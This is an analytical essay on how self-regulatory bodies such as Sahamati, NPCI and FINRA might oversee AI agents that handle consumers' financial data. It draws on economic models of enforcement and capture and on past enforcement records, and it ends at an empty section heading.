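In 2026 Sahamati Labs, Sahamati's research arm, published a draft design paper, *A Framework For AI Agents in Account Aggregator Ecosystem*. The two-sentence public announcement describes the paper as a proposal for governing agents that act on consumers' financial data, and asks for comments. The announcement doesn't cover who would register, certify, log or be responsible for an agent, so it doesn't show whether the draft gives Sahamati a real oversight role or mainly sets out a technical design.

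According to a Sahamati blog post, the paper's premise is that agents work continuously and at machine speed, so protection should come mainly from how the data is handled. Organisations would be accountable for each agent, technical limits would apply while it runs, and it would be possible to prove what it did as well as review it afterwards.

The post connects this to "trusted computation", and Sahamati Labs' *The Frontier of Innovation* lists a relevant technology, the trusted execution environment. This is a part of a computer that outsiders, including the machine's owner, cannot easily inspect or alter. In a typical design, the hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, and the data holder releases the key to the household's records only if the fingerprint matches an approved version.

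This would be much better than a quarterly declaration, because an auditor could confirm which version of the agent had read the records without taking the bank's word for it. But each update would produce a new fingerprint and need a new approval. If the bank rents its model, the developer would also have to run the model in such an environment. The fingerprint shows only that the software was approved, not whether the household got a good recommendation. Sahamati acknowledges in its post that trusted computation addresses a narrow question.

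For now, AI agents come under rules that Sahamati wrote for firms and their systems. The July 2026 code has no heading on agents, but the existing rules give some idea of where responsibility would start.

| Task | Existing rule | What is missing for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Each of a data user's gateways to the network has its own registry entry | An entry for the agent, its provider and its model |
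| Certification | The member's systems must pass technical tests | A test of the agent's advice and actions |
| Logs | The original terms require participants to keep logs of consents and data flows | Instructions, tool use, model versions and recommendations |
| Responsibility | The members involved in an exchange answer for customers' claims about it | A way to divide the loss with the agent provider and model developer |

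A company that only builds agents cannot become a data user, because the RBI restricts that role to firms under a financial regulator. The household therefore always has a licensed firm to complain about, and can take an unresolved complaint to the ombudsman of the RBI or another regulator. This strength of the Indian system depends on the agent using the network. If the household gave an unlicensed agent its banking password or a file of statements, Sahamati's rules would not apply.

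### Sahamati's conflicts of interest

Sahamati calls itself an industry alliance, and its work includes getting more firms to use the network. Under the RBI's framework, the SRO is meant to be its members' collective voice and help the network grow, while also monitoring whether they follow the rules. A scandal over an agent would damage trust in the network, which gives Sahamati some reason to prevent one but also some reason to keep one quiet. The framework requires unbiased oversight and bars other activities that conflict with the SRO's main objectives, but it does not require separate staff for promotion and enforcement.

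Members also pay fees to Sahamati and have reserved seats on its governing council, which sets up the committee that hears disciplinary cases. The council can change its terms of reference only by unanimous consent, so a single member firm with a seat could block a reform of the council. The limits on shareholding and on aggregators' board seats should stop one company from taking over, but they are less useful against an interest that all the members share, such as keeping agent audits cheap.

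Sahamati gained another source of income on December 1, 2026, when data users began paying a standard fee for records. The aggregators divide the fee with the data holders and Sahamati, but the reports by IANS and Business Standard do not give Sahamati's share. If the amount it receives rises with the number of data requests, agents could be lucrative for Sahamati, and it would lose money by suspending one. A lender might fetch a household's records once to assess a loan, while an agent that looked for a better deal every day would fetch them 365 times a year.

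The main safeguards are public prices and the RBI's power to inspect Sahamati's books. A flat annual charge would remove the incentive more directly. The new fees also give data holders a financial reason to meet Sahamati's standards, because they qualify for payment only if they meet set service levels. A data holder that falls short loses income without being fined. A similar condition for data users, such as a higher price for those that keep no agent logs, might be effective, but the RBI could well regard it as a forbidden penalty.

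Sahamati's partnership with Google Cloud raises a different problem. The two organisations are building AI tools for the network, and Entrepreneur quoted Sahamati's chief executive as speaking of "embedding AI at its core with Google Cloud". Sahamati's *Aikya Program Overview* describes a wider programme with AI and cloud companies to tackle problems such as fraud. In June 2026, slides carrying the names of Sahamati Labs and Google listed a governance framework for AI agents among the planned work.

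Google sells AI models and computing services that banks could use for agents, and it helped launch the AP2 payment protocol. It could gain a lot from a rule that favoured one kind of secure hardware or one agent protocol. Its engineers may also know more about the subject than anyone at Sahamati, so excluding them would mean losing that expertise. The RBI's framework guards against domination by "any single member or group of members", which does not obviously include a technology partner. The framework's general ban on conflicting activities could apply, and publishing the agent paper as a draft lets Google's competitors object. As a further protection, Sahamati could keep its partners out of decisions on what it certifies.

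### What other Indian SROs have achieved

Sahamati is too new as an SRO to have much of an enforcement record, but India's microfinance SROs have a longer one. The RBI recognised the Microfinance Institutions Network (MFIN) in 2014 and Sa-Dhan in 2015. Their members make small loans to poor households, many of which borrow from several lenders at once.

MFIN responded to signs of over-borrowing in July 2024. It told members not to lend to anyone who already had microfinance loans from four lenders, and capped a borrower's total microfinance debt at 200,000 rupees. That November it lowered the limit to three lenders, effective January 2025, and then postponed the change until April. MFIN could write a precise rule within months, which counts in favour of self-regulation, but it also gave its members extra time when the stricter limit would have lost them business.

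The RBI took much stronger action in October 2024, when it ordered four lenders, including the microfinance companies Asirvad and Arohan, to stop making new loans because of excessive pricing and other violations. It lifted the orders over the next three months, after the companies had changed their practices. Some of the faults concerned how lenders assessed borrowers' incomes and existing repayments, which is close to what an AI loan agent would do. Microfinance had been under recognised SROs for a decade by then, but the RBI still had to step in. Nobody knows how many problems the SROs had prevented, so the case does not show that they were useless.

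In August 2024, the RBI also recognised as an SRO the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment, whose members include online lenders. In late 2025, it recognised the Self-Regulated PSO Association, for companies that operate payment systems, under a 2020 framework. The payment association has been an SRO for about a year, which is too short to judge whether it will discipline a large member.

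These bodies mostly have the same legal design. The RBI's framework for SROs in financial markets likewise has them draw their authority from membership agreements or articles of association. But each body covers a particular type of firm, and an agent can deal with several types in one task. For the household's loan, Sahamati might oversee the use of the records, the fintech association might oversee the lender, and the payment association might oversee the company that processes the first instalment. Each could find no problem in the part it oversees while the household still ended up with a more expensive loan.

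### NPCI's market-share cap and its agent payments

NPCI has a different kind of power from these SROs because it operates the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which people use through apps to send money instantly between bank accounts. It also writes the rules for taking part. The RBI authorises and supervises NPCI. An app that loses access to UPI loses its main product, so NPCI can impose a stronger sanction than Sahamati can.

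NPCI has struggled to enforce a market-share limit on its largest participants. In November 2020, it announced that no third-party app could handle more than 30% of UPI transactions. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI extended the deadline to the end of 2024, then to the end of 2026. At the time of the second extension, PhonePe handled nearly half of all UPI transactions and Google Pay more than a third.

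NPCI had reasonable grounds for delaying enforcement. Enforcing the cap would have required apps that worked well to turn away new customers before smaller rivals were ready to take them. The cap is also a competition rule, and NPCI might be much firmer with an app that stole money. Even so, the episode shows that complete technical control of a network is not enough to ensure that a body enforces a disruptive rule. The RBI did not compel enforcement either, so a public authority with the power to intervene may share the body's reluctance.

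The same question could arise with agents, because NPCI is both promoting agent payments and setting limits on them. In October 2025, it began a pilot with OpenAI and the Indian payment company Razorpay that let people shop and pay through ChatGPT. The pilot used a UPI feature that lets a user set money aside for a merchant, who can then collect several payments from it without the user entering a PIN each time. Mondaq's *FinTales March 2026* (2026) described a broader change from AI that improves payment systems to AI that takes part in them.

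A reserved amount caps losses much as a signed card mandate does, but the agent could stay within it and still pay for the wrong loan. Sahamati's records would show that the household agreed to share its data, and NPCI's would show that the household authorised the payment. An investigator would need the bank's logs to find out why the agent chose that lender.

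## What economic theory predicts about industry enforcement

NPCI could have cut off an app that grew too large, but it kept postponing the deadline. Economic theory helps explain when a body with such power will use it and when firms will risk breaking its rules.

### When breaking a rule pays

In the simplest model, a firm complies when the chance of detection times the sanction exceeds the gain from breaking the rule:

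*chance of detection × sanction > gain*

Suppose a bank can gain 10 million by secretly instructing its loan agent to favour the bank's own loans. The SRO has a 10% chance of finding out, and would then expel the bank, costing the bank 50 million. The expected cost of cheating is only 5 million, so the bank cheats. If a public authority would also fine the bank 200 million whenever the SRO caught it, the expected cost would rise to 25 million and the bank would comply.

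The SRO could also try to catch more cheats. With expulsion as the only sanction, it would need a chance of detection above 0.2, twice the current one. With the public fine added, a chance above 0.04 would be enough.

A voluntary SRO can't simply impose the 200 million fine, because a bank whose membership is worth 50 million would resign rather than pay. The value of membership therefore caps the sanction, whatever the rulebook allows. At a detection chance of 0.1, membership would have to be worth more than 100 million to deter this bank. The SRO could ask members for a deposit or sue for unpaid fines under the membership contract, but firms that expected to break the rules might then not join. Compulsory membership makes the cap much higher, because a broker that leaves FINRA can no longer sell to the public.

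Public fines are also limited by what a provider can pay. A small agent provider with assets of 40 million can pay only 40 million of a 200 million fine. If expulsion from the industry body would cost it another 50 million, it stands to lose 90 million if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected cost is 9 million, which is less than it gains by cheating, so it cheats.

Managers also obey rules because they think they should, or because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, so the condition probably overstates how much firms cheat. It also treats the chance of detection as fixed, although an SRO decides how hard to look for violations.

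### A body that works for its members

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled how an SRO makes that decision. The players are customers, brokers, the brokers' SRO and a government. (The paper calls the brokers "agents", in the economist's sense of people who act for others.)

A broker invests a customer's money, and the result is either high or low. Only the broker sees it, so a broker with a high result can report a low one and keep the difference. The self-regulatory organization (SRO) decides in advance how often to investigate brokers and how to punish those who cheat. Customers then offer contracts to brokers, who compete for their business.

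*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) describes two ways to keep a broker honest with a customer. The "whip" is the threat of investigation and punishment, and the "carrot" is a success fee for reporting a high result. The less the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) investigates, the larger the fee must be. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the SRO maximises the welfare of its members, who receive these fees, so it investigates less often than customers would like. Competition between brokers doesn't lower the fee, because a broker paid a lower fee would do better by cheating.

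Van Koten and Ortmann put numbers on the model. An investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, so a dishonest broker can pocket 180. The SRO pays 10 for each investigation and passes the cost on to customers. Customers have other uses for their money, worth between 5 and 105 to them, and invest only if the broker offers more. Brokers dislike risk, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of their income. If the SRO investigates a share *p* of low reports, the smallest fee that keeps a broker honest satisfies

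√fee = (1 − *p*) × √180

The fees, returns and shares of customers below follow from these assumptions. The payoffs are the ones Van Koten and Ortmann calculated.

| Low reports investigated | Success fee | Customer's average return | Customers who invest | Payoff to brokers | Payoff to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

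The SRO prefers an investigation rate of 32%. With no investigations, the fee is very large but few customers invest, and at 67% many invest but the fee is small. On the same assumptions, customers would choose a rate of about 92% if they ran the SRO.

No broker cheats in any row of the table, because customers always pay enough to prevent it. Customers lose through high fees instead. An SRO's members could therefore have nearly spotless disciplinary records even if the SRO serves them at customers' expense.

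The government in the model can also investigate brokers, but each investigation costs it 40 because it knows less about the trade. It cares about customers, and acting alone it would investigate 67% of low reports. It sees what the SRO has chosen, then makes up any shortfall. If the SRO stops at 32%, the government adds its own expensive investigations, customers pay for them, and the brokers' payoff falls from 17 to 10. The brokers get 11 if the SRO investigates the full 67% itself, so the SRO does this and the government doesn't need to investigate.

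The SRO does just enough to forestall the government, so its effort depends heavily on the government's costs. If each government investigation cost 55, the government acting alone would investigate only 54% of low reports, and the SRO could investigate the same share. An SRO would likewise make less effort if its supervising agency found AI agents very expensive to examine.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested this part of the model on 168 people in a Prague laboratory, who played the SRO or the government for ten rounds. By the last rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11% expected from random play. Participants playing the government responded well almost from the start, while those playing the SRO found it harder to think a step ahead. All participants knew the payoffs, which a real SRO would have to guess.

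The threat works only if the government can see how strictly the SRO inspects. In van Koten (2018), *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, the government can check this only afterwards, so the SRO can announce strict inspections and not carry them out. The model then predicts that the SRO investigates nothing and the government does all the investigating at four times the cost. Brokers receive a payoff of 8 and customers 6, compared with 11 and 13 when the threat works. In an experiment with 216 people, 75–85% of pairs reached this outcome by the last rounds. Van Koten suggests a fairly light remedy, in which a public authority checks that the SRO does what it announced and punishes it if it does not.

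In an earlier version of the model, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), DeMarzo and colleagues found that an SRO could investigate less when investigations became cheaper. Software that lowers the cost of reading an agent's logs might therefore not increase oversight if the SRO's members decide how much to use it. Enforcement becomes stricter when customers have better alternatives to the SRO's members.

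An SRO can leave customers worse off than they would be without one. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that an SRO's investigations can crowd out reputational penalties, which benefits the SRO's members at customers' expense. For example, a household might look less closely at a bank's record of bad advice once the bank's agent has a certificate.

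All these results depend on the assumption that the SRO works purely for its members. *Reforming FINRA*, a critical paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says FINRA has industry representatives on its board but is not controlled by the industry. Public governors and SEC approval of rules should move such a body some way towards customers' interests, though the model cannot predict how far.

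### When firms choose their certifier

Several certifiers might compete to approve AI agents. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, studied how owners choose among certifiers, mainly with technical standards in mind. In their model, the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, the certifier examines it, and users decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the owner and how much they care about quality for users. The owner wants a sympathetic certifier, but users discount the approval of one that is too sympathetic.

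Suppose households will use a loan agent only if they think there is at least a 60% chance that it gives good advice, and they put that chance at 40% for an agent from an unknown provider. The provider can choose among three certifiers, all of which pass every good agent. The strict one also passes 10% of bad agents, the moderate one 40% and the lax one 80%. A lax certificate raises the chance that an agent is good to only 45%, which is too low to win customers. A moderate certificate raises it to about 63% and a strict one to 87%. The provider picks the moderate certifier because its certificate is enough to win customers and it is more likely than the strict one to pass the agent.

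Competition between certifiers therefore need not lead to a race to the bottom, as long as users know how strict each one is. A famous bank could use a lenient certifier because people already trust the bank, while an unknown company would need a stricter one. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole) found a similar pattern among real standard-setting bodies. Bodies friendlier to technology owners asked for fewer concessions, and the standards owners brought to them tended to be better.

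Households are unlikely to know much about certifiers of AI agents. If they assume every certifier is moderately strict, the provider will go to the lax one, and only 45% of the agents it passes will be good. The same could happen if a law required a certificate without specifying how strict the certifier must be.

Accreditation could help by excluding the lax certifier. In Lerner and Tirole's model, however, regulation sometimes cannot do better than private choice, and partial regulation can even reduce welfare when the standard is attractive to begin with. In the example, excluding the lax certifier does not help households that already know to ignore it.

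Certifiers could also compete on speed. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole consider certifiers that give up some accuracy for a quicker decision. A provider that updates its agent every week would find a quick certifier very attractive. Giving the whole job to one SRO would stop providers from shopping around, but it would also give that SRO the market power that DeMarzo and colleagues describe. Who pays the certifier also matters, and experiments on inspectors have tested this directly.

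### The case for letting firms police one another

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, one argument for self-regulation is that the SRO investigates more cheaply than the government. In the example, an investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40. People who have built loan agents may know where to look for a hidden instruction, and member firms may speak more freely to an engineer from the industry than to a prosecutor.

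An SRO may also respond faster when circumstances change, as the Heritage Foundation's paper acknowledges. MFIN's lending limits are one example. Self-regulation can also reach across borders. The management scholar Andrew King argues in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "firms can regulate where nations cannot." A bank in Mumbai and a model developer in California could sign the same code without waiting for a treaty.

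Firms also have a selfish reason to police one another if outsiders can't tell them apart. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a shared fishing ground that any one user can ruin. If one bank's agent empties customers' accounts, people may stop trusting every bank's agent. Careful banks then gain from restraining the careless one, even though they compete with it.

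Barnett and King tested this on the US chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a self-regulatory programme whose first codes took effect around the end of 1989. They measured how 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other firms with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and after the programme began it was negligible.

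This is good evidence that firms share a reputation and that a programme can help protect it, but much weaker evidence that the programme made plants safer. Responsible Care had no outside certification when it began, and other researchers found that its members did not cut pollution faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest that it may have protected the industry's reputation by giving the public more information about members' plants. A programme for AI agents could also calm the public through open days and quick explanations after accidents without making any agent more reliable.

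Shared reputation also tempts firms to free-ride. Barnett and King found that membership gave a firm's share price no extra protection from other firms' accidents, so a firm could get the same protection without joining. Many firms joined anyway. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which followed chemical firms for ten years, found evidence that they took part to sustain a generally useful institution rather than to gain a benefit reserved for participants.

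Membership shows that a firm is better than its rivals only if the programme keeps poor performers out, usually by making membership too costly for them. The programme also needs a credible check, such as an outside audit, and outsiders who can reward or punish individual firms. In many industries, competition law stops a trade body from controlling and punishing its members. A statute that authorises an SRO to discipline its members can remove this obstacle and so strengthen self-regulation.

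### Capture of private bodies and public agencies

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires regulation that is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This became known as the theory of capture. An industry can use the state's power to obtain subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitutes and, above all, keep out new competitors. Stigler thought firms would often prefer entry barriers over subsidies, since they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

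Industries can win these favours because a few producers with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little (ProMarket, 2021). For example, a bank would send three lawyers to a meeting about how to audit loan agents, while a household that might lose 790 would not send anyone.

Capture can make rules too strict as well as too lax. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how safety rules that may do good overall can still favour large firms, which bear the costs more easily. The US banking reforms of 2010, for example, led many smaller banks to leave the market. An SRO dominated by large banks could require AI agents to have a certificate that small providers cannot afford, and then rarely check the agents it had certified.

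Stigler's theory was about government regulation, so it also casts doubt on the idea that a public agency would cure an SRO's faults. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the government acts in customers' interests. A captured agency that cared partly about brokers' profits would want fewer investigations, so the SRO could satisfy it with less enforcement. A related objection, in the Heritage Foundation's paper, is that a self-regulator entangled with government often becomes a cover for protecting established firms. A law that made membership of an AI body compulsory would make expulsion a more serious penalty, but it would also give existing members some control over who could enter the market.

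Stigler's claim is too strong as a general law. ProMarket's fifty-year reassessment points out that the United States abolished much of its airline and trucking regulation in the decade or so after he made it, and also adopted extensive consumer and environmental rules that are hard to explain as benefits to industry. But it accepts that business greatly influences regulation, and recommends designing institutions with their officials' incentives in mind.

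A second overseer helps most when the same firms can't easily influence both. The SEC's review of FINRA's rules at least gives outsiders a chance to object. That protection is weaker if the objectors lack money and expertise, or if officials at both bodies hope to work for the firms they oversee.

### Where AI agents strain the assumptions

In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, an investigation always establishes whether the broker cheated. But an investigator might read every log of the loan agent and still not know whether a poor recommendation came from a hidden preference, an honest mistake or chance. If investigators recognised only one in three of the violations they looked at, the chance of detection for the bank that faced a combined sanction of 250 million would fall from 0.1 to about 0.033. Its expected sanction would then be about 8 million, and the bank would cheat.

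However, some violations should be easier to detect than they were with human brokers. Software can check every payment against the customer's permission, which brings the chance of detecting an unauthorised payment close to 1, so even a modest fine would be enough to deter them. The theory therefore gives more reason for optimism about enforcing payment limits than about enforcing the quality of advice. It is also of little use for faults the bank doesn't know it has, because a fine can't deter an accident directly, though it gives the bank a reason to test its agent more carefully.

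Membership is worth more to a firm that expects to stay in the industry longer. Suppose it is worth 10 million a year, or 50 million over five years. A start-up that expects to sell its agent business next year would lose only 10 million if the SRO expelled it, so with a 0.1 chance of detection, its expected loss is 1 million. It also has little reason to protect the industry's reputation, because others will bear most of the damage. Large banks are probably stable enough for the theory to apply, but young agent providers may not be.

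It is also unclear whose reputation would be at stake. If a retailer's shopping agent and a bank's loan agent run on the same model, a scandal at the retailer could frighten the bank's customers, and a bankers' SRO would have no power over the retailer.

The threat of public action is perhaps the weakest assumption. The supervising agency needs people who can examine an AI agent, the legal power to get the evidence, and the will to punish a large firm whose customers depend on it. If everyone knows the agency lacks one of these, the SRO in the model can go back to investigating 32% of low reports instead of 67%. The RBI's orders against four lenders in 2024 show that an agency can act forcefully on ordinary loans, but not that it could analyze a faulty AI agent.

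An agency without that expertise could still check whether the SRO did the inspections it promised, much as van Koten recommends. The RBI, for example, could count the agents Sahamati had examined and read the reports, but it would need its own or independent engineers to judge whether the examinations were any good.

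## The enforcement and capture record in securities and card payments

In 1996 the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory body it oversaw, for failing to police powerful firms in a market the NASD owned. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, and FINRA is now asking the SEC to undo part of the remedy.

### The NASD and the even eighths

The NASD oversaw brokerages and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Trading on Nasdaq ran through market makers, firms that quote one price at which they will buy a share and a higher price at which they will sell it. The difference, called the spread, is income for the market maker and a cost to the investor.

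*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, which were then quoted in eighths of a dollar, and found that market makers hardly ever used the odd eighths for 70 of them. Quoting only even eighths keeps the spread at 25 cents or more. At a 25-cent spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250, compared with $125 at a one-eighth spread. After newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, market makers in several of the largest stocks began quoting odd eighths almost immediately, and spreads in those stocks fell by about half.

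The SEC (1996) found that the NASD had known of the problem long before the newspapers did. By 1990 the NASD had information about the even-eighths convention, spreads that barely moved, and market makers who retaliated against rivals for offering better prices, but it did not use its surveillance and enforcement staff to investigate whether anyone had broken a rule. The SEC attributed the NASD's failures partly to the "undue influence" of market makers over its regulatory work.

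Some of the neglected rules were simple. A market maker had to trade at the price it quoted and report most trades within 90 seconds. Many repeatedly broke both rules, and the NASD did not adequately enforce either. The reporting deadline was easy to check, and software can easily check an AI agent's payment limits too, but these checks won't deter anyone if the body that runs the software ignores the results.

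The NASD also made some applicants for membership meet criteria that were not in its rules, took too long over their applications and placed improper restrictions on their business. This combination of obstacles for new firms and leniency towards established ones is much what Stigler's theory of capture would predict, although the SEC made no finding about any particular application.

The SEC did not fine the NASD, because the NASD committed itself to spending an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, examination, enforcement and internal audit. The order also imposed 14 undertakings. The most important changed who controlled the organisation:

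- Public and other non-industry members had to fill at least half the seats on the board and on several committees.
- Staff gained sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute, and committees of member firms lost their say in whether to bring a case.
- Lawyers employed as hearing officers had to preside over disciplinary proceedings.
- An independent consultant had to report on progress, at first after six months and then yearly for three years.

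Under another undertaking, the NASD had two years to build an audit trail that followed each order from when a brokerage received it until the trade was done, with synchronised clocks across the market. Someone investigating an AI loan agent would want much the same kind of audit trail.

The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings about its conduct, so no court tested them. The case for misconduct is still strong, because the SEC published a long investigation report alongside the order, and the Justice Department had reached an antitrust settlement with 24 market-making firms a few weeks earlier.

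It is harder to say how much credit the SEC's statutory authority over the NASD deserves. The SEC had that authority the whole time, yet about six years passed between the NASD's first warnings and the order. But the SEC could rebuild the NASD's board and staff against the wishes of powerful members, and no outsider could have done that to a purely private body.

Christie and Schultz could also expose the convention from outside because Nasdaq quotes were public. A loan agent's recommendations go to one household at a time, so outside academics could not study them the same way unless a rule or a court gave them access to the logs.

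### FINRA's request for an industry majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives outnumber public ones on its board. *Election Notice*, published in April (FINRA, 2026), puts the current board at 22 to 25 members. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten, and public governors hold the remaining 11 to 14.

FINRA's proposed board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The chief executive would keep a separate seat. On a 13-member board, seven industry governors would outvote five public governors even if the chief executive sided with the public governors. On a 20-member board, with ten industry governors and nine public ones, the chief executive could produce a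 tie by siding with the public governors.

| | Current board | Smallest proposed board | Largest proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry governors | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Public governors | 11 to 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Industry governors could also hold majorities on the executive, finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

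FINRA says its board appoints public governors from candidates put forward by the nominating committee, so the committee may matter as much as the board. If the industry had a majority on both, it could choose the people who are supposed to represent everyone else. Public governors could not have a material business tie to a member firm, but an industry majority could still favour candidates who were unlikely to challenge it.

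FINRA argues in a fact sheet, *Modernizing FINRA's Governance Structure*, that circumstances have changed since the NASD adopted its public majority. The NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so FINRA no longer regulates firms that trade on a market it owns. FINRA also expects the new board to be more efficient, draw better on industry expertise and include firms of more sizes and types. Bureaucracy Times reports that FINRA points to the safeguards that would remain, including professional staff who decide on enforcement, independent adjudication, internal audit and SEC oversight.

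The sale of Nasdaq removed the NASD's commercial interest in keeping market makers happy, but market makers are still members and still have an interest in how strictly FINRA examines them. Several of the remaining safeguards come from the 1996 order, which required the independent enforcement staff and the internal audit. Those safeguards would survive the change, but the enforcement staff answer to the board, which approves major financial decisions.

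For AI oversight, expertise is a more persuasive reason to have industry members on the board, because few public governors are likely to have run an AI agent in a brokerage. But FINRA could hire engineers or set up an expert committee without giving brokerages a majority, and brokerage executives aren't necessarily software experts either.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with FINRA. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, argued in an earlier submission, *FINRA Governance Review*, that a board with 13 public and 10 industry governors still let the industry "exert substantial control". PIABA's *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA's Systematic Problems* (April 2026) grants that FINRA does useful work and is worth fixing, but maintains that FINRA has had decades to protect investors better and has failed to do so.

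Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, made nearly the opposite complaint. She argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA is no longer self-regulation, because it has considerable government-backed control over member firms without being a government body. On that view, an industry majority would give brokerages back something they had lost. It would do nothing for customers, who are also affected by FINRA's decisions but have no vote in its elections.

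The comment period closed on December 4, 2026, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page, and the SEC has until about July 2027 to decide. FINRA has separately applied for relief from the 1996 undertaking on board and committee membership, because public governors would hold less than half the seats under any version of the plan. The SEC could stop the change by refusing either request.

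### Fewer cases since 2016

FINRA publishes yearly figures on its disciplinary work. They fell steeply after 2016.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 1,434 | 921 | 808 |
| Fines | $174 million | $61 million | $57 million |
| People suspended | 727 | 472 | 375 |
| People barred | 517 | 386 | 246 |
| Firms expelled | 24 | 16 | 2 |

The number of actions fell further to about 450 in 2023, then rose to about 550 in 2024. Fines totaled roughly $89 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024.

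A shrinking industry explains little of the drop. Between 2016 and 2020, the number of member firms fell by about a tenth and the number of registered brokers by about 3%, while disciplinary actions fell by 44%. The two main remaining explanations are better conduct and weaker policing, and the figures alone can't separate them. For example, if brokers commit 1,000 violations in a year and FINRA finds 10% of them, it brings 100 cases. A fall to 50 cases the next year could mean that brokers committed half as many violations or that FINRA's detection rate fell to 5%.

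Policy changes could also reduce the number of cases. FINRA might close more minor matters with a cautionary letter, or combine ten small charges into one large case. Its recent decision to examine some lower-risk firms less often could also lower the number, even if those firms behave the same way as before.

Total fines are an even poorer guide, because a single case can dominate a year. In June 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest ever, and ordered about $12.6 million in restitution. The fine matched the total of all FINRA fines in 2020.

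The Robinhood case is also the closest in FINRA's record to one about an AI agent. Robinhood used software it called "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options, which can lose money quickly. FINRA found that Robinhood's supervisors gave the bots little oversight, and that the bots approved thousands of customers who did not meet the firm's own criteria or who gave contradictory answers. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings.

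FINRA held the brokerage responsible for decisions its software made without needing a rule about bots, and it could do the same with a loan agent. The fine was around 6% of Robinhood's revenue for 2020, which is serious but probably not enough to make a fast-growing firm regret automating its approvals. The bots were simple compared with a language model. They applied fixed criteria badly, and an examiner could show that by comparing the criteria with the approvals. When an agent weighs a household's whole situation, an examiner has less to compare its decisions against.

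Eckert and Paredes's 2026 review of FINRA's enforcement programme dealt largely with how FINRA treats the firms it investigates. Its recommendations could give firms more transparency, more chances to defend themselves early and easier ways to earn credit for cooperating, according to experts quoted in Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. FINRA appears open to the recommendations. Credit for cooperation could be valuable in a case involving an AI agent, because a firm hoping for a smaller penalty has a reason to hand over logs before anyone orders it to. But if FINRA adopts the changes and cases then fall again, the changes will be another possible explanation for the fall, and outsiders will have to consider it alongside the existing ones.

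The SEC, which supervises FINRA, is also changing course, and has adopted a "back to basics" approach to enforcement under its chairman, Paul Atkins. Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, advises brokerages not to read this as a change in what regulators care about, but brokerages may not take that advice. DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts that an SRO will relax its enforcement if it expects less enforcement from the government.

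FINRA's finances give a little more evidence about its incentives. FINRA (2026) accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use, so it has no obvious reason to fine firms to pay its staff. It does, however, return surplus income to its members. *Plaintiff's Bar Urges FINRA To Reject Industry's Arbitration Recs* reports that PIABA objected when FINRA announced it would return $50 million, pointing out that member firms were liable for more than $75 million in awards that customers had won between 2019 and 2023. FINRA does not owe those awards itself, but a body with more customers on its board might have considered putting the surplus into a fund for people whose awards went unpaid.

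Enforcement statistics omit misconduct that regulators fail to detect, which for years included the largest fraud in the securities industry. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage that the NASD and later FINRA supervised, while stealing from clients of the same firm's advisory business. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's operation between 1992 and 2008 but had never uncovered the fraud.

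An overseer of AI agents could get a better measure of violations by checking a random sample. If it drew 1,000 of a bank's loan recommendations at random and found 30 that broke the standard, it could estimate a violation rate of 3%, give or take about one percentage point. It could repeat this each year, and the estimate would not rise or fall with the number of investigators. Checking is much cheaper with agents that keep full logs than with human brokers, whose conversations often leave no record. The estimate would still miss any fault that the reviewers could not recognise.

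### Brokers who stay after misconduct

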